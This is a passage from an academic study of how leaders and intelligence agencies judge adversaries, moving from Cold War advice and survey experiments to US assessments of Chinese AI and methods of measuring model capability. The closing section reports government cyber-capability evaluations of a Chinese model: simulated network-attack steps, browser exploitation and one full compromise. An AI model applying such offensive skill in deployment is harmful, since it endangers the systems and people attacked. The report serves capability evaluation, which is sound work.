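Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* won two prizes in 2016, one for work on international security and one from the diplomatic studies section of the International Studies Association. In her curriculum vitae, Yarhi-Milo (2022) lists reviews in *Foreign Affairs*, the *Journal of Politics* and *Political Science Quarterly*, among others, and a response essay she wrote for a July 2015 roundtable on the book. New archival evidence is more useful than prizes for judging whether the book's theory is true.

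The State Department's main expertise lies outside military hardware, so the subjects its officials discuss can test the part of the thesis about organizations. Robert Schub, a political scientist at Rutgers University, collected what senior officials told presidents on 61 occasions between the Eisenhower and Carter administrations when the United States considered using force. The collection contains 5,404 statements by 176 people, ranging from interjections in meetings to long memoranda. Schub coded 475 passages by hand as military or political. Military passages covered the quality, capabilities and location of forces, while political ones covered subjects such as the adversary's resolve or its domestic divisions. A program trained on these passages then classified the rest. On passages not used in its training, the program matched the hand coding 88 percent of the time.

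State Department officials talked more about politics than officials elsewhere did. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, for example, Pentagon officials compared the merits of airstrikes and of mining harbors, while diplomats discussed how Moscow would react and how North Korea would answer an approach. On a scale from 0 (military content) to 1 (political content), the Pentagon's advice in that crisis averaged 0.35 and the State Department's scored 0.89. The usual gap was much smaller. Across Schub's statistical models, State Department advice scored at least 0.09 higher than that of other bureaucracies. Schub also used a cruder measure that labeled each bureaucracy's advice in a crisis as either political or military. On that measure, the difference lost statistical significance when Schub compared bureaucracies within the same crisis, but regained it when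 the comparison was limited to the State Department and the Pentagon.

Diplomats also expressed about 12 percent more uncertainty, which Schub measured by counting words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable." Part of the reason is that political questions are harder to answer. A government's willingness to fight, for example, is harder to observe than a missile site, which a satellite can photograph. Officials in every bureaucracy tended to sound less sure when the subject was political.

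Schub's third result is that an official's department did not predict how aggressive a policy the official would recommend in a crisis. This does not support the old saying that where officials stand depends on where they sit, which implies that diplomats would recommend peace and the Pentagon would recommend force. In nearly half the cases, the State Department and the Pentagon's civilian leaders took equally aggressive positions. The Pentagon was more aggressive in 30 percent of cases and the State Department in 25 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An official's department did predict the kind of information the official would bring to the president, and together these findings fit the organizational expertise hypothesis well.

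The same result raises a question about the leaders in Yarhi-Milo's cases. A president who reasons from Soviet behavior and ignores missile counts may only be listening to the secretary of state, whose department specializes in foreign politics. Vance and Shultz both held that post. But departments can't fully explain these views, because Brzezinski worked in the White House when he drew up a table that left out weapons, and Weinberger ran the Pentagon but based his view of Gorbachev on ideology. Yarhi-Milo looked for signs that officials held the views that suited their departments and found none. Vance and Weinberger kept defending their views long after leaving office.

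Schub's evidence comes from crises, when a president has to decide quickly whether to use force, while Yarhi-Milo's concerns beliefs about an adversary's long-term plans. Schub also measured what advisers said, not what presidents believed after hearing it. *Wars of ignorance* (Schub, 2025) addresses how advice affects those beliefs. It argues that leaders consistently silence advisers from the diplomatic bureaucracy, who are the most likely to tell them what nobody knows, and therefore feel certain about how a war will unfold. The book's cases include the Bay of Pigs and the Iraq War, according to Rutgers University's *Robert Schub Publishes Wars of Ignorance* (2025).

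Advisers can also influence leaders by controlling the agenda and applying political pressure, which Jost, Kertzer and colleagues list alongside counsel in *The Role of Advisors*. These channels matter for the idea that leaders rely on personal impressions, because an impression can be secondhand. In early 1939 Chamberlain relied on Henderson's impression of Hitler at least as much as on his own. Carter read Brzezinski's interpretation of Soviet conduct every week for almost three years before he adopted much of it. Historians who find a leader reasoning from vivid information therefore also need to ask who supplied it.

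### Beyond Western democracies

All the officials described so far served democracies, and the thesis may not apply to other political systems. Joseph Stalin offers a partial comparison. *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 15* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018) reviews a book by Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott that traces intelligence failures to leaders' personalities. Stalin rejected repeated warnings before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Four months later he accepted intelligence that Japan did not intend to attack Siberia, and moved large numbers of troops west to defend Moscow.

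Bar-Joseph and McDermott think that Stalin had learned from the first disaster. Erik Dahl, one of the reviewers, was less sure, because the main evidence of learning is that Stalin ignored intelligence the first time and heeded it the second. For the selective attention thesis, the episode shows that a dictator can overrule his intelligence services, as Chamberlain and Reagan did. It doesn't show that he used different indicators from theirs, since the dispute was over warnings of an attack, not weapons counts or personal impressions. Yarhi-Milo, who also reviewed the book, wondered whether wars that began with a successful surprise could support general conclusions. Her own cases may have a similar limit. They all come from years when relations with the adversary were changing dramatically, so they are weaker evidence of how leaders and agencies judge a rival during a long and fairly stable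 competition.

The type of government may matter less than how information moves inside it. Mastro's *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* summarizes Jost's argument in *Bureaucracies at War* that the design of a state's national security institutions explains its leaders' misjudgments about conflicts better than regime type or the leader's personality does. Schub expects the division of labor among American departments to appear in most countries, because most have both a foreign ministry and a defense ministry. He makes an exception for rulers who punish advisers so harshly that the advisers stop giving honest advice. Former members of Saddam Hussein's government have indicated that nobody dared to challenge his view of events before the 2003 war.

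## Experiments and surveys with officials and the public

Historians cannot rerun 1980 to learn how Carter would have judged the invasion of Afghanistan if he had never met Brezhnev, but experimenters can make a similar comparison on a small scale. They write a short scenario, known as a vignette, and randomly assign participants to read a version in which a state sends a signal or one in which it doesn't. The two groups should then be alike in politics, experience and temperament, apart from accidental differences. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the signal caused the difference.

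A vignette is much simpler than a real crisis. To see how much this matters, Ryan Brutger, Joshua Kertzer and colleagues repeated several experiments with more and less abstract wording in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023). Telling people that a scenario was hypothetical made no substantive difference, but adding context weakened the effects. A signal that changes people's minds in a vignette with little context will therefore probably have less effect on a president, who also receives many other reports.

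### Threats and Israeli legislators

*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports another survey experiment, run with the public and with members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. It tested whether tied hands and sunk costs change how people rate a state's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm even when doing so brings losses. Both signals changed how the public and the politicians rated resolve.

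How credible the legislators found a signal depended on their general disposition in foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. This fits the archives, where Brzezinski and Vance read the same reports and disagreed. The average effect fits the archives less well, because a line of text in a survey is hardly vivid, yet it moved politicians in the direction that signaling theory predicts. That is evidence against any strong version of the subjective credibility hypothesis in which costs matter to leaders only when a personal experience makes them vivid.

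This result does not directly refute the selective attention thesis, because resolve is different from intentions. Brzezinski and Vance could have agreed that Moscow was resolved to hold Afghanistan and still disagreed about whether it would go further. The experimenters also showed the signal to every participant meant to see it, so their design cannot test the part of the thesis about what a busy leader notices in the first place.

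In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo tested which clues people use to judge resolve. They ran a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a situation at once so that researchers can separate their effects. Ordinary citizens relied heavily on capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions. Capabilities bear more plainly on resolve than on long-term aims, because a state with few forces is less able to stand firm. This may explain why the result seems to differ from the Cold War cases, in which leaders seldom argued from missile numbers.

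Citizens in the same study thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies, and so did a group of elite decision makers. Many theorists had expected the opposite, because democratic leaders face higher audience costs. If officials in Beijing also see democracies as less resolved, an American president gains less from a public commitment on AI than those theorists would expect.

### Reassurance and prior beliefs

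Reassuring a rival is harder for a state than looking tough. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) studied costly reassurance through two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. A concession that required sacrifice widened the disagreement between optimists and skeptics, because the people who needed reassurance least changed their minds most. In theory, it should have brought the two groups closer together. Kertzer and colleagues attribute the wider disagreement to motivated skepticism, the tendency to accept information that fits one's beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't.

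An invented example shows how this result can coexist with the one from the Knesset. Suppose half of an audience are hawks who put the probability of hostile intentions at 0.7, and half are doves who put it at 0.3. After a concession, the doves drop to 0.1 and the hawks stay where they are. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.4, while the gap between the two camps grows from 0.4 to 0.6. An experimenter who looks only at averages will report that the signal worked.

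The Iran experiments are good support for what the archives suggest about prior beliefs. Historians have to consider whether Weinberger and Shultz disagreed about Gorbachev because they had seen different information. An experimenter can rule that out by showing everyone the same text, but can't randomly assign people to be hawks. Something that tends to accompany hawkishness, such as party loyalty, may therefore explain part of the result, especially since the Iran agreement divided American politicians so sharply.

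How people read a signal also depends on whether it is hostile or conciliatory. *Quick on the Draw* describes an experiment with a representative sample of the US public. Participants took the mobilization of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility, but they did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. Some of this may be sound judgment, since withdrawn troops can return. It may also feel safer to distrust a friend than to trust an enemy, but that justifies a cautious policy, not a different belief about what the other state wants. If Chinese officials react as these Americans did, a slight tightening of chip controls will do more to convince them of hostility than a large relaxation will to convince them of goodwill.

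Both of these studies used members of the public, and officials might respond differently. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) compares 162 pairs of treatments that researchers had given to both political elites and ordinary people. Kertzer concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups decide. Many of the differences in their attitudes come from who belongs to the elite rather than from what its members know about foreign policy. Public samples are therefore more useful than critics suppose, although an average over 162 comparisons doesn't guarantee that any one result would hold for a cabinet.

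### Chinese and American respondents

The archival cases include no Chinese observers, but *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024) reports a survey experiment that Kertzer, Brutger and Quek ran with the public in both China and the United States. In a security dilemma, one state takes steps to protect itself, and another sees those steps as a threat and responds in a way that makes the first feel less safe. The danger is greatest when people know that their own country's motives are defensive and fail to realize that foreigners may not know this. The experiment produced evidence of this kind of thinking, which was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents.

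Kertzer, Brutger and Quek also tested a popular remedy, asking people to consider the situation from the other side's point of view. This changed respondents' policy preferences, but often toward escalation rather than cooperation. One plausible reason is that people who imagine the rival's fears may conclude that the rival is about to act on them. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a monograph on Chinese and American patterns of judgment, also treats perspective taking as a remedy with its own risks.

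These results show that the security dilemma extends beyond Western observers. They are weaker evidence about China's leaders, who have access to secret reports and spend their careers on such questions. Chinese respondents may also be careful about what they tell pollsters.

*The Damocles Delusion* presents evidence that feeling powerful makes people perceive more threat. In an American experiment, rising power made people feel more threatened than declining power did. The paper also reports a text analysis of Cold War documents from *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published archive. Documents that conveyed a stronger sense of American power also tended to convey more fear of the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. The archival result is only a correlation, and officials may have stressed American strength because they were already worried. Together with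 the experiment, though, it gives a reason to expect alarm in Washington even while American companies lead, whereas the capabilities thesis implies that AI spending should worry Beijing more.

The public's reactions can also influence leaders who don't share them. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2024) describes a survey experiment in which aggressive rhetoric from a foreign leader raised the approval a president could expect from going to war and made compromise less valuable. Because such rhetoric changes a president's incentives, the president might respond to a speech even after correctly judging that it revealed nothing about the other leader's intentions.

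Leaders who want to step back from a confrontation have the reverse problem. The University of Hong Kong's research page *Faculty members* describes an experiment by Quek and colleagues during the trade war between China and the United States. They found that some ways of presenting de-escalation as a win reduced the damage to the Chinese government in public opinion. But the same language from the American side could undermine the Chinese government's effort, even if the Americans were the ones backing down. An American president who calls an AI agreement a victory may therefore make it harder for Beijing to win public support for the same agreement.

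*Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), by Kertzer and colleagues, reports that American foreign policy elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. The paper compares seven pairs of surveys taken between 2004 and 2024, covering 4,852 elites and 13,687 members of the public. Such misjudgments are a problem for tied-hands signals, which are credible only if observers can estimate how severely voters would punish a broken promise. Officials in Beijing are unlikely to judge American voters much better than Washington's own specialists do.

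### Diplomats and military officers

In Schub's records, diplomats told presidents more about politics and the Pentagon told them more about forces, but the records can't rule out that presidents simply asked each department about its own subject. A survey avoids this problem by asking every official the same question. Casler (2024), in *Credibility, Organizational Politics, and Crisis Decision Making*, gave crisis vignettes to more than 250 US national security officials and analyzed older surveys of elites. Diplomats based their advice on what was at stake for the country's reputation, and military officials based theirs on the forces available.

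In an earlier draft, *Credible To Whom?* (2021), Casler traces this difference to training and daily work. Diplomats spend their careers maintaining relationships, so they think of credibility as a willingness to keep commitments, while officers learn what can go wrong in an operation and think of it as the capacity to keep them. In 1948, State Department officials wanted to send troops to Greece to show American determination against a communist takeover, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered any such deployment militarily unsound. Casler described another disagreement between the two groups, over Berlin that same year, in a talk for defense officials summarized in SMA's *Credibility, Organizational Politics, and Crisis Decision Making* (2023). Diplomats feared that leaving the city would weaken American credibility everywhere, while military officials urged withdrawal because they expected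 to lose a fight there.

Casler concludes that diplomats are generally more willing than military officers to use force, whereas Schub found that an official's department did not predict how aggressive the official's advice would be. Their conclusions may differ partly because they compared different people. Casler's theory is about uniformed officers, while Schub compared the State Department with the Pentagon's civilian leaders, who never went through an officer's training.

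Casler's experiment indirectly supports the organizational expertise hypothesis. It shows that officials from different organizations attend to different features of the same crisis. But the experiment concerned American credibility, and an officer who considers American capabilities when giving advice may not judge Chinese intentions by Chinese capabilities. Officials also choose their careers, so the differences could reflect who joins each organization rather than what they learn there. Casler cites earlier research suggesting that people do not pick these careers to suit their policy preferences, which makes this less of a concern.

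### Overconfidence among professionals

Intelligence agencies have more time and information than leaders do, which may make their judgments better. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman has tested one part of good judgment, knowing how sure to be. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all students in advanced military education programs. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 estimates. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

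When the students gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. Statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen groups were overconfident, and so were both civilians and officers.

Friedman scored each estimate by squaring its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and an official who answered 50 percent to everything would score 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of officials did worse than 0.25. They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but this method adds a large penalty for confident errors. Someone who says 90 percent and is right 57 percent of the time scores about 0.35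 (0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9²), but would score about 0.25 by saying 57 percent.

Overconfidence also makes people harder to persuade. In the earlier example, a large concession should have lowered a hawk's estimate of a rival's hostility from 0.9 to 0.75. When Friedman's officials said 90 percent, they were right 57 percent of the time. If the hawk had started at 0.57, the same concession would have lowered the estimate to 0.31. The 57 percent is an average over many unrelated questions, so it shouldn't be used to correct any particular hawk's estimate. But it shows that a signal can fail because the observer was too sure beforehand, even if the observer weighs the signal properly.

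Friedman also found that officials lean toward believing whatever a question proposes. He asked some how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 percent, but they came to 110, and the total was above 100 for 244 of the 280 questions in this part of the study. An analyst who is asked only how likely it is that China seeks dominance through AI may therefore overestimate it. Friedman recommends weighing several explanations at once, which here would include commercial profit and fear of falling behind.

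About two minutes of training improved officials' scores. Friedman randomly assigned some officials to read about the overconfidence of earlier participants. They averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not read about it (lower scores are better).

These findings don't establish whether professionals judge better than leaders, because no political leaders took part in Friedman's study and the officials gave quick survey answers rather than an agency's finished product. The officials were about as overconfident as 775 other people who took one of the same surveys, which suggests that working in national security does not by itself improve these intuitions.

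Friedman reviews studies of actual intelligence forecasts, which reach different conclusions about whether analysts are overconfident. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates and found that they were overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that 99 forecasts by American analysts were too confident on some subjects and not confident enough on others. Analysts may be able to learn how confident to be when events eventually prove them right or wrong, but events seldom settle judgments about a rival's long-term intentions so clearly.

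Groups may not judge adversaries much better than individuals do. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues compared how individuals and small groups judged an adversary's resolve. Groups started with higher estimates and revised them less when new information arrived. This may be one reason the joint American estimates of the late 1980s lagged behind Reagan, although the agencies' attention to Soviet forces could explain the delay on its own. In three earlier experiments, published as *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it. Giving the group a hierarchy did not significantly reduce the bias.

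### An experiment with leaders and analysts

None of these studies presented participants with signals about AI, and none compared political leaders with intelligence analysts. An experiment that did both could also test what people choose to read and how meeting someone in person affects them, which ordinary vignettes leave out.

Researchers would recruit analysts from several intelligence agencies, along with legislators and former cabinet officials to represent leaders. Everyone would read a one-page brief about a rival state and estimate the probability that it means to use AI to expand its power. They would then have twenty minutes to read from a folder too long to finish in that time. The folder would contain figures on the rival's compute, a record of costly actions such as opening data centers to inspectors, and an account of a private meeting with the rival's leader. Software would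 log which documents each person opened and for how long. Finally, participants would give a new estimate and their reasons for it.

The researchers would vary the contents at random, so that compute was growing or flat, the inspections did or did not take place, and the rival's leader was warm or cold. Half of the participants would hear the leader's assurances from an actor in the same room, and the other half would read the same words in a transcript. The assurances would cost the rival nothing in either version, so any difference between the halves would come from the personal encounter. The competing explanations make different predictions:

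| Explanation | What would move leaders | What would move analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Selective attention | The meeting, especially in person, and documents that fit their first estimate | The subject their own agency knows best |
| Capabilities thesis | Growth in the rival's compute | Growth in the rival's compute |
| Behavior thesis | The inspections | The inspections |

Any difference between real leaders and real analysts could still come from the kind of person who enters politics. To check this, researchers could run a second version that randomly assigns mid-career officials to play a president or an analyst. If those playing presidents gave more weight to the meeting, the role itself would be at least partly responsible.

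Finding enough leaders would be difficult. Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the 5 percent significance level. They would need about 98 leaders in each of two groups to test whether a warm meeting shifts leaders' estimates by that much. To test whether it shifts leaders' estimates 10 points more than analysts', they would need about 196 people in each of four groups. Roughly 390 of those people would be leaders, and the US Congress has only 535 members. Researchers would need fewer people if they took each person's estimate before and after the signal and measured the change.

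Friedman got more than 90 percent of students in most groups to participate by making the survey part of their courses and giving each student feedback. That could work for analysts and mid-career officials, but few senior politicians take such courses. Access would be even harder to get in China. Researchers could survey the public there, as Kertzer, Brutger and Quek did, or scholars of foreign policy, but neither group has the secret reports or private meetings that China's leaders have.

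## What American intelligence agencies measure and publish about Chinese AI

American intelligence agencies keep most of their work on Chinese AI secret, but a law requires them to publish a yearly summary of the threats they see. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), has about a page on AI. ODNI coordinates 18 agencies, and its National Intelligence Council prepared the report with all of them. The page has no figures about Chinese AI except one date, though it should have many about chips and data centers if agencies reason from what they can count, as the organizational expertise hypothesis predicts.

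### The assessments of 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 edition, analysts wrote that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. In American intelligence reports, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 percent. A year later, they called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and wrote that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030." They were now describing China's capabilities as well as its intentions, and they stated the intentions without "almost certainly."

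AI also became more prominent. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares three editions. In 2024 analysts mentioned AI's potential for economic disruption and for designing new chemical weapons. By 2026 they were describing how armies had used AI in recent wars to influence targeting.

The 2030 date comes from an AI development plan that China's State Council, its cabinet, published in 2017. The plan set the goal of reaching a world-leading level in AI and becoming a major center of AI innovation by that year. American analysts added the goal of displacing the United States, which is not in the plan. The inference is a small one, since China could hardly lead the world without passing the current leader, but it turns a target for Chinese industry into a plan against a rival.

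The 2026 report gives no sources for its judgments, so readers have to infer the judgments' basis from the wording and from what analysts could have known.

| Judgment in the 2026 assessment | Likely basis |
|---|---|
| China aims to displace the United States as AI leader by 2030 | China's own published plan |
| China is the most capable competitor in AI | Measured capability, with no measurement given |
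| China is driving AI adoption at scale, at home and abroad | Resources such as talent and data, plus costly action in the form of state funding |
| China will speed up efforts to depend less on the United States for chips and AI | Costly action, and published plans |
| Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 | Not stated, but not military strength alone |

The judgment about China's AI aims therefore seems to rest on a published plan, which counts against a simple reading of the theory. The analysts never argue that China must want dominance because it has so many chips. They treat missiles differently, which the agencies have counted for seventy years and still count readily. They project that several countries' missiles able to threaten American territory will grow from a combined total of more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

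Even on military subjects, American intelligence agencies assess China's plans separately from its forces. They report steady but uneven progress in the forces China would need to seize Taiwan, yet judge that its leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027. Analysts in the late 1980s rarely separated the two so clearly, and kept citing Soviet military modernization as a guide to Gorbachev's aims.

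A serious weakness of this evidence is that published reports will overrepresent published plans, because an analyst can cite a State Council plan publicly without exposing a spy or an intercepted call. The classified version may well rest on chip counts. A government plan is also more than talk once ministries have spent money on it. The hypothesis could account for the use of plans, since reading Chinese documents may be one of the things agencies know best. But a hypothesis that fits both missile counts and policy documents predicts very little unless someone establishes beforehand what each agency's analysts work on.

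### Criticism of the published reports

The main problem with the AI page is that its description of China as the "most capable competitor" is too vague for a reader to base a decision on or check later. It would be true whether China trailed the United States by two months or by two years. The page also went out of date quickly, because analysts used information available up to 14 March 2026 and Chinese companies released several much stronger models in the following months.

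Other critics object to omissions. Defense One pointed out that the 2026 report and hearing had almost nothing on AI in election interference and disinformation, which intelligence officials had discussed at length in 2024. A friendlier review in The National Interest (2026) praised the cyber analysis and rated the report above the intelligence analysis in the administration's own strategy documents. But the reviewer thought the report hedged on the most pressing threats, including cyber operations already under way and the most likely form of a Taiwan crisis.

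Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, told senators that the order of topics matched the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Drug gangs and migration therefore come first, and the overview of China begins on page 21. This order affects what a busy reader notices, but it is not evidence that anyone changed the judgments about AI.

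Judgments can also change before they reach the public. Gabbard described an August 2025 data-extortion operation in which the attackers used an AI tool. Defense One called the operation "China-run," but Gabbard attributed it only to "cyber actors" in the published text of her opening statement.

### Who assesses Chinese AI

The directors of the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) sat with Gabbard at the hearing. The CIA recruits human sources and analyzes information of every kind. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American systems. The Defense Intelligence Agency studies foreign armed forces, so studying the Chinese military's use of AI is largely its job. In September 2026 the NSA and the FBI issued an advisory with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Investigators for the House Homeland Security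 Committee (2026) then used it in an inquiry into Chinese AI models, which the committee conducted jointly with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

The most detailed public measurements come from outside the intelligence community. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests American and Chinese models and publishes the scores.

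### From chips to capabilities

Analysts gauging a country's strength in AI can start with its chips. Factories print chips on round slices of silicon called wafers, and some of the chips on every wafer fail. Suppose Chinese factories process 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 AI chips. They produce 240,000 working chips a month if 40 percent of the chips work, but only 120,000 if 20 percent do. Satellites can find the factories, but companies guard their failure rates closely.

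Customs records and company accounts cover China's legal chip imports. Analysts learn about smuggled chips from court cases, resellers' advertisements and informants, but they must guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Without knowing the total, they can't tell whether a seizure of 1,000 chips means that enforcement is working or failing.

The chips need a great deal of electricity. Satellite images show a data center's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, which give a rough idea of how much power it can draw. A hypothetical site that draws 100 megawatts holds about 71,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, the site performs about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is a measure of how much training it could do. If the site instead draws half the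 power, its chips do half as much work per watt, and they run at 20 percent of full speed, the total falls by a factor of eight. Satellite images might not show any of these differences. They also might not show the site's purpose, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

Talent and money are easier to follow, but they are only inputs to AI development. Analysts can count research papers and graduates, track where leading researchers take jobs, and read company accounts. In January 2026, Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares in Hong Kong. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the company's 2025 revenue as $105 million and reports that revenue had doubled every year since 2022.

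Finally, analysts can test Chinese open-weight models themselves, because the weights are on a public website. CAISI staff downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, Z.ai's June 2026 model, and ran it on servers they controlled, using Z.ai's recommended settings. They reproduced a few of the company's own scores to check that the model was set up correctly, then ran a longer list of tests. Some of these tests are private, so developers can't train models on the questions.

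CAISI combines the results using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability and difficulty are equal and rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each subject area equal weight. It then reports ability on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

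In its spring 2026 evaluation, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Unlike a missile, an AI model is a file that can be in many places at once. The House Homeland Security Committee complains that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Counting copies is therefore pointless. The measure that matters is the computing power available to run them, which anyone with the chips can supply.

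Copying also affects what a test score means. The committee accuses major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them, a technique known as distillation. A score measures what the resulting model can do, but it is a poorer guide to what the developer could build without American models to learn from, and so to where Chinese AI would be in two years if American companies managed to block distillation.

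Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries, which is why Washington wrote the license rule of November 2026. A model trained in a rented data center in Southeast Asia adds nothing to China's electricity use, and analysts who count only the chips inside China will miss it. If they instead count every chip that a Chinese company might rent, they will probably count some chips several times, because different customers could rent the same ones.

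American and Chinese developers both test models for weeks or months before release and may keep the strongest ones to themselves, so a comparison of released models could be wrong in either direction. The committee reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it does, American analysts will lose their best indicator, and they may take the absence of visible models as a sign of either weakness or secrecy.

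Civilian and military uses also overlap. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American firms need a license to export controlled goods to it. An annex to the committee's report covers Z.ai's links to the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, but the company's models also do ordinary office work. A test can show that a model can write code to break into a browser, but a security company can use the same skill to find and fix browser flaws.

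### How far behind is China?

The usual measure is how many months earlier an American model reached the level of today's best Chinese model. The result depends heavily on who chose the test. The tracker in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the overall index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and is useful here because it covers the same Chinese models as CAISI.

| Chinese model | Basis of the comparison | American model at the same level | Lag |
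|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests only | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

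Much of the difference comes from private tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Opus 4.8 scored 61.

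*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern in a wider comparison of 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months during 2026 on its own index. Both compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with the United States. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, but a closed Chinese model would not count in China's favor on either measure.

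CAISI's figures deserve the most weight, because it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results and because developers can't prepare for the private ones. But CAISI is an American government body comparing American companies with Chinese rivals, and its testing choices affect the results. For the capability tests of GLM-5.2, American developers switched off some of their public models' safeguards so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. That is reasonable for measuring capability, but few customers can use the American models in the form that was tested. GLM-5.2 also scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a special prompt that Z.ai recommends.

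In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. The change is mild evidence that CAISI does not slant its findings against Chinese models.

The gap looks different in other units. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. An easy test can produce a gap that small because no model can score above 100 percent, however good it is. On one mathematics competition in CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. A lag measured in months can also mislead, because it can stay the same while the gap in capability grows. By CAISI's scores, the American frontier rose about 460 points in the eight months after GPT-5. If progress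 doubled in speed and China stayed eight months behind, the gap would grow to 920 points, and the odds ratio from 14 to about 200.

Impressions of a Chinese model can change quickly when government agencies test its cyber skills. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found it well behind the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved attacking a browser component, the best American models gained full control of the target in about 20, and Kimi K3 in none. A model this far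 behind can still be dangerous, since Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten tries, though the network had no defenders.

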